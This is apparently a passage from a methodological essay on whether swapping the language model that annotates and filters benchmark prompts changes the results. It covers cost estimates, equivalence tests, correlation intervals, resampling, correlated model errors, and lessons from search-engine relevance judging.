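It also helps to include models of similar ability, because a swap test with only widely spaced models could make any two annotators look interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found that nearly all their combinations of prompts and judge were much less accurate when comparing models close in ability. With GPT-4o as judge and the AlpacaEval prompts, agreement with human votes dropped by 25 points for models within about 40 rating points of each other on Chatbot Arena.

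### A small design

Four annotators, three judges and five draws are enough for a useful test. For example:

| Family | Annotators | Judge | Other tested models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 |
| None of these | | | 8 |

GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Luna provide the comparison within a family, since Luna is much cheaper and presumably weaker. Of the 12 combinations of annotator and judge, three use the same model in both roles, one uses two OpenAI models, and eight use models from different families. The 20 tested models exclude the annotators, because a model may have a larger advantage than its relatives on a benchmark it annotated.

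Four annotators with five draws each give 20 benchmarks. Each of the three controls also needs five draws, which adds 15. The totals are:

| | Four annotators | With the three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of 500 prompts | 20 | 35 |
| Answers from 20 tested models | 200,000 | 350,000 |
| Rankings, one per benchmark and judge | 60 | 105 |
| Verdicts, with both orders of the answers | 1,200,000 | 2,100,000 |

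The judges all score the same answers, so adding a judge doesn't require new answers. The real totals would also be lower, because a prompt that appears in several benchmarks needs answering and judging only once. With the fixed random numbers described above, annotators that agree more produce benchmarks that share more prompts, so the test needs fewer answers and judgments.

On a smaller budget, it would be reasonable to drop some draws before dropping a judge or a control. Three draws still give a rough estimate of the random variation, but detecting an interaction requires at least two judges.

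### What the labelling costs

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* estimates that labelling 200,000 prompts costs $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and $45 with Llama-3-70B. Both estimates assume 250 tokens per prompt, or 50 million tokens in total, at $10 and $0.90 per million tokens respectively.

This leaves out most of the text that the annotator reads and writes. The instruction with the seven questions accompanies every prompt and is about 300 words long, or roughly 400 tokens, so the 250 tokens can't include it. The annotator's reply also costs money, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. A bare list of criterion numbers takes perhaps 15 tokens, but an explanation of each criterion might take 300.

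Under those assumptions, the annotator reads 130 million tokens and writes 3 million without explanations or 60 million with them. GPT-4-Turbo's output price was $30 per million tokens, so the cost with explanations would have been about $3,100, six times the published estimate.

The estimate is also too high in one respect, because it covers all 200,000 prompts, including those that the pipeline removes before labelling. If only the 75,000 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled remained, GPT-4-Turbo could have labelled them with explanations for about $1,200. Labelling only the 25,000 or so that passed GPT-3.5-Turbo's filter would have cost about $400. The actual bill may have been close to $500 after all, but a swap test without GPT-3.5-Turbo's first pass would probably cost more per annotator.

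Newer models vary widely in price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026, the same price as in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, as does Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, while Google Cloud charges $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, which matches the price for shorter inputs in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*.

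The table applies these prices to 200,000 prompts:

| Annotator | BenchBuilder's method | With instruction and bare list | With instruction and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (2023 model) | $500 | $1,390 | $3,100 |
| Llama-3-70B (2024 price) | $45 | $120 | $171 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $400 | $1,160 | $3,440 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $100 | $290 | $860 |
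| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $100 | $296 | $980 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5 | $15 | $43 |

Reasoning could add a good deal to these costs. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Google Cloud bills it as output. If Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per prompt, the cost would rise by $2,400, even if its reply were only a list. However, Anthropic halves its prices for batch work that can wait, and OpenAI also has a half-price tier.

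One round of labels with explanations would cost about $2,700 for the four annotators in the small design. Adding a second round to measure each annotator's consistency, plus a test of GPT-6.2 Sol with a reworded instruction, would bring the total to about $6,300.

Judging would cost several times as much. If each verdict takes 2,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, 2.1 million verdicts would cost about $26,000 at list prices, or $18,000 with the discounts from OpenAI and Anthropic. Generating the answers might add $2,300 if the tested models cost about as much as GPT-6.2 Sol on average. BenchBuilder's labelling estimates omit both expenses because they cover only building a benchmark, not testing whether its annotator matters.

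## Deciding whether two annotators give equivalent benchmarks

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two annotators do not differ. A small swap test will rarely produce enough evidence to reject that assumption, even if they do differ. A nonsignificant result therefore cannot establish equivalence, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out.

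Checking a claim of equivalence requires knowing how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and published claims often omit this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original and found that none set a numerical limit on the difference in advance. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* doesn't set one either when it reports a "similar improvement in quality" with Llama-3-70B as annotator.

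### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the annotators differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence that they don't:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Estimate the difference and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate.
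3. Calculate a 90% confidence interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
4. Declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin on both sides.

The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether the difference is below the upper limit, and the other whether it is above the lower limit.

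In BenchBuilder's swap test, separability was 4.4 points higher with GPT-4-Turbo as annotator than with Llama-3-70B. The researchers published no standard error for this gap, so suppose the standard error is 5 points. That is plausible because the two random baselines differed by the same amount, two pairs of models, though one such comparison is weak evidence. The 90% interval is then 4.4 ± 8.2, or −3.8 to 12.6. The interval includes 0, so the test doesn't show a difference, and it extends beyond an equivalence margin of 10 points, so the test doesn't show equivalence either. With the same gap, the test would show equivalence only if the standard error were below 3.4 points.

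Even two identical annotators would probably fail this test. With a standard error of 5 points, the interval fits inside the margin only if the observed gap is below 1.8 points, and that would happen 28% of the time.

Singh gives a formula for planning a large enough test when two models answer the same questions. If *p* is the share of questions that only one of them gets right and *m* is the margin, the number of questions needed is

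*n* = *p* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / *m*)².

For MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for a margin of 1 point. These figures are too low to give the intended 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. Each of the two one-sided tests succeeds 80% of the time, so both succeed only 60% of the time. Correcting this means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which raises the first figure to about 3,000. The formula doesn't apply directly to separability, but halving the margin in a swap test would also require about four times as many draws.

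Equivalent totals can also hide differences that cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems, repeating the comparison five times. The versions' accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. The same could be true of the benchmarks built with BenchBuilder's two annotators, one of which left 5 of the 45 pairs of tested models unseparated and the other 7. If all 5 are among the 7, the benchmarks disagree on only 2 pairs, but if none are, they disagree on 12. An equivalence test on separability should therefore come with a count of these disagreements.

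### Choosing the margin

Researchers have justified their margins in different ways. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares English and Korean versions of puzzles, uses a margin of 10 points because that is also the tolerance for its difficulty levels. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points within a group of similar models because the gap between groups was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

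For annotators, a natural basis for the margin is the gain over random prompts. Drug trials offer a precedent, described in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator. The largest permissible margin is the established drug's whole effect compared with a placebo. Researchers usually choose a smaller one, so that the new drug must preserve a set part of the effect. GPT-4-Turbo's selection raised separability by 22.2 points over the average of the random baselines, which gives these margins:

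| Share of the gain to preserve | Largest acceptable loss of separability |
|---|---|
| More than none | 22.2 points |
| Half | 11.1 points |
| Three quarters | 5.6 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points |

A margin of 10 points is lenient, since an annotator could lose 45% of the gain and still pass. With the assumed standard error, the interval ends at a loss of 12.6 points, so the data rule out losing the whole gain but not losing half of it.

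A margin in points can also become meaningless when the tested models change. In BenchBuilder's comparison with 20 models, the gain over random prompts was only 5 points. With a margin of 10, a random selection could have counted as equivalent to the one GPT-4-Turbo made. The FDA warns of the same problem in comparing two drugs, which may have similar results because both work or because neither does.

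EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European drug regulator, describes a trial with three groups, given the new drug, the established drug or a placebo, as the best design scientifically. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial probably couldn't have detected a difference between the two drugs either. A random baseline provides the same check in a swap test, without the ethical objection to giving patients a placebo.

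It is therefore safer to fix the share of the gain in advance than the number of points. Let *A* be the separability with the original annotator, *B* with the new one and *R* with random prompts. The new annotator preserves at least a share *k* of the gain if

*B* − *kA* − (1 − *k*)*R* ≥ 0.

The builder calculates this quantity with its 90% interval and requires the whole interval to be above zero. For BenchBuilder's annotators, the quantity is 6.6 points when *k* is a half and 1.1 points when *k* is three quarters. Meeting the requirement in the second case would take a standard error below about 0.65 points, which is very unlikely with a single benchmark per annotator.

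This version of the test is one-sided, which suits a builder who wants to replace an expensive annotator with a cheap one and would accept a better benchmark. Someone who wants to know whether the two annotators are interchangeable needs to test against both limits.

### Rank correlations with few models

Rank correlations are even less certain than the BenchBuilder results suggest. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models is the Fisher transformation:

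*z* = arctanh(*r*), with limits tanh(*z* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3)).

Both of BenchBuilder's annotators had a correlation of 0.964 with human votes on ten models. This gives *z* = 2.00, with limits of 1.26 and 2.74, which convert back to correlations of 0.85 and 0.99. The formula is for Pearson correlations. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives a version for Spearman correlations that widens the interval for *z* by a factor of √(1 + *r*²/2). With that version, the lower limit for the correlation falls to 0.80.

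A test of synthetic scenarios compared even fewer models. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise when sharing one person's data exposes someone else's. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the 97 original scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote 17 new ones. The researchers reported a correlation of about 0.93 between the rankings of eight models on the two sets, but the overall accuracies they published give only 0.83.

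| Comparison | Models | Correlation | Basic Fisher interval | Spearman version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchBuilder and human votes, either annotator | 10 | 0.964 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| IDP-Bench, as reported | 8 | 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.99 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| IDP-Bench, from published accuracies | 8 | 0.83 | 0.31 to 0.97 | 0.18 to 0.98 |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the rankings are stable across generators. The four weakest models did keep the same places, but the four strongest changed order so much that the correlation among them is −0.4. Qwen2.5-72B moved from fourth place on the scenarios it had written to first on Claude's. Chance could easily explain these changes, because the top four were within 1.1 points of each other on the original set, and Qwen2.5-72B came first on the new set by one answer out of 153. The experiment is too small to show whether the choice of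 generator affects the order of the strongest models.

The Fisher intervals are rough. They assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the models are an independent random sample. Benchmark builders choose their models deliberately, often several from one family, so ten models may provide less information than ten independent ones. The approximation is also unreliable with so few models and correlations close to 1.

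The builder should calculate an interval for the difference between the two annotators' correlations, rather than rely on a separate interval for each. Both rankings use the same models and the same human votes, so some of their errors are shared and cancel out in the difference. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for deciding whether one correlation is higher than another, but a nonsignificant result wouldn't show that the two are equivalent.

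### What to resample

Bootstrapping, or resampling the data with replacement, can take the place of the Fisher formula. The meaning of the interval depends on what is resampled:

- **Verdicts:** *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* resamples the judge's verdicts. The two verdicts on each prompt are related, so resampling them separately could make the intervals up to 29% too narrow. It is better to resample prompts and keep their verdicts together.
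- **Topics:** Two prompts from the same topic are also related. Resampling whole topics takes this into account.
- **Draws:** The repeated draws in the swap-test protocol capture the chance involved in selecting prompts.
- **Tested models:** Resampling these shows how much the result depends on which models were available.

Deutsch and colleagues tested several of these choices on data from automatic summarisation. They split the summarisation systems and input documents into halves, calculated a 95% interval for a correlation on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. They did this 1,000 times for each of three datasets:

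| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resampling documents only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Documents correspond to prompts in a swap test, and systems correspond to tested models. Resampling only the documents worked worst, which suggests that an interval based on prompts alone would be much too narrow for predicting results on new models. Adding prompts may not make those predictions much more precise. When *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used a larger set of documents, intervals from resampling systems alone narrowed by only 1% on one dataset and 6% on another.

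The human side of a comparison needs resampling too. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. The published interval treats the benchmark ranking as exact, so it leaves out part of the uncertainty. Treating the human ranking as exact in a swap test would also understate the uncertainty.

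Repeated draws make the basic analysis simple. Suppose a builder makes five draws, using the same random numbers for both annotators, and annotator A's separability exceeds B's by 5, 8, 2, 6 and 1 points. The mean difference is 4.4, as in BenchBuilder's test, but the standard error is now only 1.3. With five values, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.13 instead of 1.645, so the interval runs from 1.7 to 7.1. The annotators are equivalent within a margin of 10 points, even though A is detectably better. *NOLLI* likewise reports four models whose scores in the two languages differed detectably, but by no more than 4.8 points.

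The interval from 1.7 to 7.1 applies only to the models in the test. To generalise to similar models, the builder must resample the models as well, using the same resampled list for both annotators. Sampling ten models with replacement produces duplicates, so on average about one pair in ten would consist of a model and its own copy. No benchmark can separate such a pair, so the builder should leave these pairs out when calculating separability.

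### Error that more prompts cannot remove

If one annotator chose all the prompts, resampling them cannot show what another annotator would have chosen, no matter how often it is repeated. The same is true of any other factor that was held fixed.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, offers a framework for this problem called total evaluation error. It describes each score as a sum of effects:

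score = overall mean + item + wording + temperature + judge + interactions + remaining error.

The item is whatever the judge scores, and the wording refers to the judge's instruction. Temperature controls how random the judge's output is. One possible interaction is that a judge gives certain items unusually low scores. The remaining error includes differences between repeated runs.

Each of these effects has a variance, which measures how much it differs from case to case. For *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* repeated runs, the variance of the average score is

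σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(wording)/*V* + σ²(judge)/*M* + σ²(item × wording)/*NV* + σ²(item × judge)/*NM* + σ²(wording × judge)/*VM* + σ²(other)/*NVM* + σ²(repeat)/*NVMR*.

Messing's full formula has two more terms, for the interactions of temperature with items and wordings. Adding items reduces every term with *N* in its denominator but leaves σ²(judge)/*M* unchanged. With a single judge, that term is the full σ²(judge).

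Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges and 141 answers from four models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and interactions between items and judges accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instruction on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. These shares depend on the judges and on the design, including the number of judges and items.

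In a second study, Messing used 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, scored by three judges with five wordings each. The target was the average over all the judges and wordings. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because more data only narrowed the interval around the result for that one combination.

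Both studies concern judges, and nobody has published similar figures for the annotators of a prompt-curation pipeline. But the same reasoning gives a formula for them. Suppose *A* annotators each label the pool *L* times, and the builder makes *B* draws of *n* prompts from each set of labels. For a tested model's average score, the variance is roughly

σ²(annotator)/*A* + σ²(labelling run)/*AL* + σ²(prompt)/*ALBn*.

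The formula assumes independent draws and one fixed judge. With several judges, it would also need terms for the judges and their interactions with annotators.

For example, suppose a model's expected score varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 2 points and between labelling runs with one of 1 point, while scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 40 points. With one annotator, one run and 500 prompts, the variance is 4 + 1 + 1,600/500 = 8.2, so the standard error is 2.9 points. Other designs give these results:

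| Design | Standard error from prompts alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, 500 prompts | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| One annotator, 5,000 prompts | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Four annotators, 125 prompts each | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Four annotators with 500 prompts between them give a more precise result than one annotator with 5,000. The 5,000-prompt design is also the most misleading, because a 95% interval computed only from the variation between prompts would contain the average over annotators 37% of the time.

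Estimating the variation between annotators requires several of them. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between annotators runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two annotators, and from about 0.6 to 3.7 times with four. A small pilot study, which Messing recommends, can show which source of variation is largest, but it won't measure the variation between annotators precisely unless it includes many of them.

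Whether the interval should include variation between annotators depends on the claim. A builder who wants to replace GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B only needs the difference between those two models, which the test measures, so the interval can leave this variation out. It should be included if the builder claims that any competent annotator would do, because that claim also covers models that were not tested.

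### Fixing the analysis beforehand

A swap test leaves the builder many choices, and a builder who settles them after seeing the results could make almost any two annotators look equivalent. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured a similar problem in social science. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models and several prompt wordings, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

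Labels from the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, even when no one tried to manipulate the results. A researcher who deliberately chose the combination of model and wording could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 68.3% of the real effects.

These percentages don't apply to benchmarks, since Baumann and colleagues used the labels in regressions rather than to select prompts. But a benchmark builder faces much the same choices. Four possible replacement annotators, two wordings, two cut-off rules and three measures of agreement give 48 results to choose from. If each result had a 5% chance of wrongly showing equivalence and they were independent, there would be a 91% chance that at least one did. The real chance would be lower because the results overlap, but it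 could still be far above 5%.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and wording in advance and reporting every combination tested. For a swap test, the registration should also include the cut-offs, the tested models, the measure, the margin and what to resample. Results close to the margin need particular care, because error rates in the social science tests approached 70% for results near the threshold of significance.

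The builder should also decide in advance how to combine several results. If equivalence requires passing on all three measures, the builder can use an ordinary 90% interval for each, because a false claim of equivalence would require every test to pass. If passing on any one measure is enough, the intervals must be wider to allow for the extra chances of a false pass. The same applies to comparisons among several annotators. For example, a claim that four annotators are interchangeable requires all six pairs to pass.

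## What similar gains across annotators show

Benchmarks built with BenchBuilder beat random selection by similar amounts whether GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-3-70B annotated the prompts. This suggests that GPT-4-Turbo isn't the only model that can tell useful prompts from useless ones. Two models from different companies might do about equally well for at least four reasons, some more reassuring than others.

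### Four explanations for the same result

Some prompts test models better than others, and both annotators may be identifying those prompts, as perhaps any capable model can. If so, the annotators would select mostly the same prompts, and the prompts both select should separate models better than those only one selects.

The annotators may also choose different prompts that work equally well. If the pool contains far more good prompts than the benchmark needs, each annotator can find enough without finding the same ones. A benchmark of prompts that only GPT-4-Turbo accepted would then do about as well as one of prompts that only Llama-3-70B accepted.

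A shared bias could also produce similar gains. For example, both annotators might overrate technical prompts and underrate requests for feedback on an essay. Both benchmarks would still beat random selection if technical prompts separate the tested models well. To check for this, people who know the subjects could label a sample of the prompts that both annotators rejected. If they find many good prompts, mostly in a few subjects, the annotators probably share a bias.

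Similar gains might also mean that almost any filter for long or technical prompts beats random selection. A full swap test includes a length rule as one of its controls, and if that rule achieved the same gain without any annotator, it would support this explanation.

| Explanation | Overlap between the selections | Gain from a length rule | Good prompts that both annotators reject |
|---|---|---|---|
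| Same real quality | High | Small | Few |
| Different but equally good prompts | Low | Small | Many, in all subjects |
| Shared bias | High | Small or large | Many, in certain subjects |
| Almost any such filter works | High or low | As large as the annotators' | Few or many |

Overlap is the easiest of these to measure, but high overlap could reflect either real quality or a shared bias, and telling them apart requires human labels. More than one explanation can also be true. For example, a length rule might account for half of the gain, with real judgement and a shared preference for code contributing to the rest.

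The BenchBuilder researchers have published none of these three observations for their two annotators. LMSYS found that GPT-4 beat a weaker model more often on prompts with higher quality scores, which is consistent with the scores measuring real quality. It is also consistent with the scores tracking prompt length, if longer prompts are harder for weak models.

### Changing the people who label search results

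Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, faced a similar problem decades ago. They test search systems on a fixed set of queries and documents, with labels marking which documents are relevant to each query. People often disagree about relevance, so the systems' ranking might depend on who labelled the documents.

The best-known test is Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), which used data from TREC, a workshop series run by the US standards institute NIST. According to NIST slides, one primary and two secondary assessors independently labelled documents for each query, and 14 people took part in all. Choosing one of the three sets of labels for each of 48 queries gives 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys. Voorhees ranked the search systems using different answer keys and compared the rankings.

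The labels differed a lot. Any two assessors' lists of relevant documents had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.42 to 0.49. If each assessor had marked 100 documents as relevant, an overlap of 0.45 would mean only 62 were on both lists. Yet NIST reported an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings of systems, so two rankings put about 97% of the pairs of systems in the same order on average.

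Only the comparisons between systems were stable. Voorhees points out in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes. A strict assessor lowers every system's score but does not necessarily change how the systems rank. Disagreements about single documents also tend to average out over many queries.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on a newer collection of 43 queries. Eight retrieval researchers relabelled passages, two for each query, on a four-point scale. When the scale was reduced to relevant or not relevant, the overlap between the original and new labels was 0.45 to 0.48, much as in the older study. Rankings based on the new labels had an average Kendall's tau of 0.879 with the original ranking. (Parry and colleagues list an overlap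 of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.890 for Voorhees's work, which may come from TREC-6, a second collection that she studied.)

### Forty-two sets of labels from language models

Language models now do much of this labelling. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of model-made labels from a 2024 competition, each covering the same 4,423 query-passage pairs from 25 queries. Agreement between model and human labels was low, with kappa ranging from 0.06 to 0.29. But when the researchers used each set to rank search systems, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 to 0.95 with the ranking from human labels.

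Some of the entries amount to small swap tests, because a team used the same method with different models:

| Method | Model | Kappa with human labels | Kendall's tau with the human-label ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no filter, then an average of three scores | GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Same | Llama-3-70B | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Same | Llama-3-8B | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Simple instruction | GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
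| Same | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.08 | 0.92 |

With the simple instruction, GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled only 777 pairs irrelevant, while people labelled 2,005. GPT-4's total was much closer, at 1,834, and its kappa was nearly three times as high as GPT-3.5-Turbo's. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels produced a ranking of the systems slightly closer to the human one than GPT-4's labels did.

These results make it more plausible that BenchBuilder's annotators chose different prompts that work equally well. They also show that a good ranking is weak evidence of good labels. One set in the collection had a kappa of only 0.06, little better than chance, but its ranking still had a Kendall's tau of 0.87.

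The comparison with BenchBuilder is imperfect because relevance labels are used to score results for a fixed set of queries, while BenchBuilder's labels determine which prompts enter the benchmark. BenchBuilder's labels also clearly affect its ranking, since randomly chosen prompts produced a ranking that matched the human one much less closely. The labels must therefore carry some useful information, though they may simply favor long prompts.

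### The top of the leaderboard

A high overall correlation is weak evidence of which systems are best. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, report this objection from Clarke and Dietz, who found that model-made labels did not reliably identify the top search systems. In one demonstration, a system that Clarke and Dietz designed to exploit a publicly known labelling method ranked 5th under the model's labels and 28th under human labels.

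The arithmetic supports the objection. Thirty systems make 435 pairs, and reversing the order of the top five changes only 10 of them. Kendall's tau between the original and changed rankings is

τ = 1 − 2 × 10/435 = 0.954.

This correlation is higher than the average in Voorhees's study and higher than that for any of the 42 sets of model-made labels, even though the best system has dropped to fifth place. Adding more systems of widely different quality makes a high correlation easier to achieve, as Balog and colleagues note, but does not help anyone choose between the top systems.

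The overall ranking can also stay stable while particular kinds of system move a lot. Parry and colleagues found that search systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed places most under the new labels. These include the strongest systems in the comparison. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern when they told six language models to label passages in different roles, such as a subject expert or a fact checker. The roles mostly made the models stricter or more lenient. With the larger models, the overall ranking of search systems stayed stable, but certain types of system moved more than others.

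BenchBuilder's swap test has the same limitation. The Llama-3-70B benchmark apparently made no confident reversals, so any errors in ordering the top models would have to involve models that the benchmark or the votes could not separate. But those are the comparisons that matter to someone choosing between leading models.

### When two models make the same mistake

Agreement between two annotators is good evidence that their labels are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They took pairs of models, kept only the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. The answers came from two public collections, Stanford's HELM and a Hugging Face leaderboard:

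| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Increase if both models have the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both models share a base architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

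A regression estimates each increase while holding the others fixed. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than the developer. Two accurate models from different companies would be expected to share more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

The regression cannot establish what causes these associations. Models from one developer probably make similar mistakes because they share training data and methods. Accurate models might make similar mistakes partly because many of the questions they still get wrong have a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, so even unrelated models would tend to choose the same answer. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since some wrong options attract more people and more models than others.

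Replacing one strong annotator with another from a different company may change less than it seems to. A weaker annotator's mistakes might be more independent, but it would make more of them.

#### Yes-or-no labels

Kim and colleagues' measure does not carry over directly to BenchBuilder because each of BenchBuilder's criteria has only two possible answers. If two annotators are both wrong about whether a prompt requires domain knowledge, they must have given the same answer. The useful figure is how often both annotators are wrong about the same prompt.

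Suppose two annotators are each right on 85% of labels. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, of labels, and they agree on 74.5%. If they make the same mistakes, both are wrong on 15% and they agree on every label. At a fixed accuracy, higher agreement therefore means more shared mistakes. But high agreement alone is not enough to infer shared mistakes, because annotators who make fewer mistakes would also agree more often.

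#### Rubric judges of different kinds

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring something, like BenchBuilder's seven questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of model that score answers, essays and dialogues against rubrics. Three of the models were ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which explain each verdict. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer. Models with such different designs might make different mistakes.

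The language models mostly made the same errors as Jev and the Decider. In the cases where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also made these errors.

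Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human labels. On a set of whole dialogues, for example, the human raters agreed with one another even less than the models agreed with the human labels. Label mistakes are a less likely explanation for a set of essays by language learners, where the human raters agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of 0.50. Jev and the language models averaged 0.38 with one another and only 0.18 with the human labels. Shared strictness could explain much of this, since Jev and all three language models gave lower scores than people did on six of the seven sets with graded criteria. Comparing two equally strict models would not reveal this strictness.

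#### A shared shortcut

The cause of the models' errors is sometimes clear. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) had nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI label passages for relevance. The most common error was to label a passage relevant when people had labelled it irrelevant, and these passages often contained words from the query without answering it.

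The passages GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly called irrelevant. For Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 78% and 68%. All nine models showed a difference in the same direction. The wrongly labelled passages also contained more of the query's words than passages that were relevant. Inserting query words into random passages made the models more likely to call them relevant.

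Several of these models agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with one another in earlier studies, so the problem did not show in overall agreement. Replacing GPT-4 with Llama-3-70B would not have exposed it either. A prompt annotator could similarly use technical vocabulary as a shortcut for judging difficulty, though none of these experiments tested prompts.

### Two annotators that agree 85% of the time

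Suppose annotators A and B label 1,000 prompts, after an earlier pass has removed the obviously weak ones. Each selects 525. That is close to the share in GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels, where about 53% of the prompts that scored at least 5 also scored at least 6. Experts then label the same prompts:

| | Good, according to experts | Poor, according to experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both select | 405 | 45 | 450 |
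| Only A selects | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Only B selects | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Both exclude | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 735 | 265 | 1,000 |

The annotators agree on 850 prompts (85%), with a kappa of 0.70. But 240 of the 400 prompts that both exclude (60%) are good. Each annotator agrees with the experts on only 64% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.26.

The pipeline would still do well in a swap test, because 86% of the prompts each annotator selects are good, compared with 73.5% of all the prompts. Both benchmarks could therefore beat random selection by the same amount, but comparing them would not reveal the 240 good prompts that neither contains.

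The experts' labels also show that the annotators make many of the same mistakes. Each annotator misses 285 of the 735 good prompts, and 240 of these are missing from both selections. If the misses were independent, the overlap would be about 111 (285 × 285/735).

Whether this matters depends on what the 240 prompts are. If they are a random mixture, the only effect is a smaller pool of good prompts. If most are requests for legal letters or comments on short stories, a model that is good at writing but weak at code will rank too low on both benchmarks. Voorhees similarly recommends a small, fair set of labels for search tests over a larger one that may be biased.

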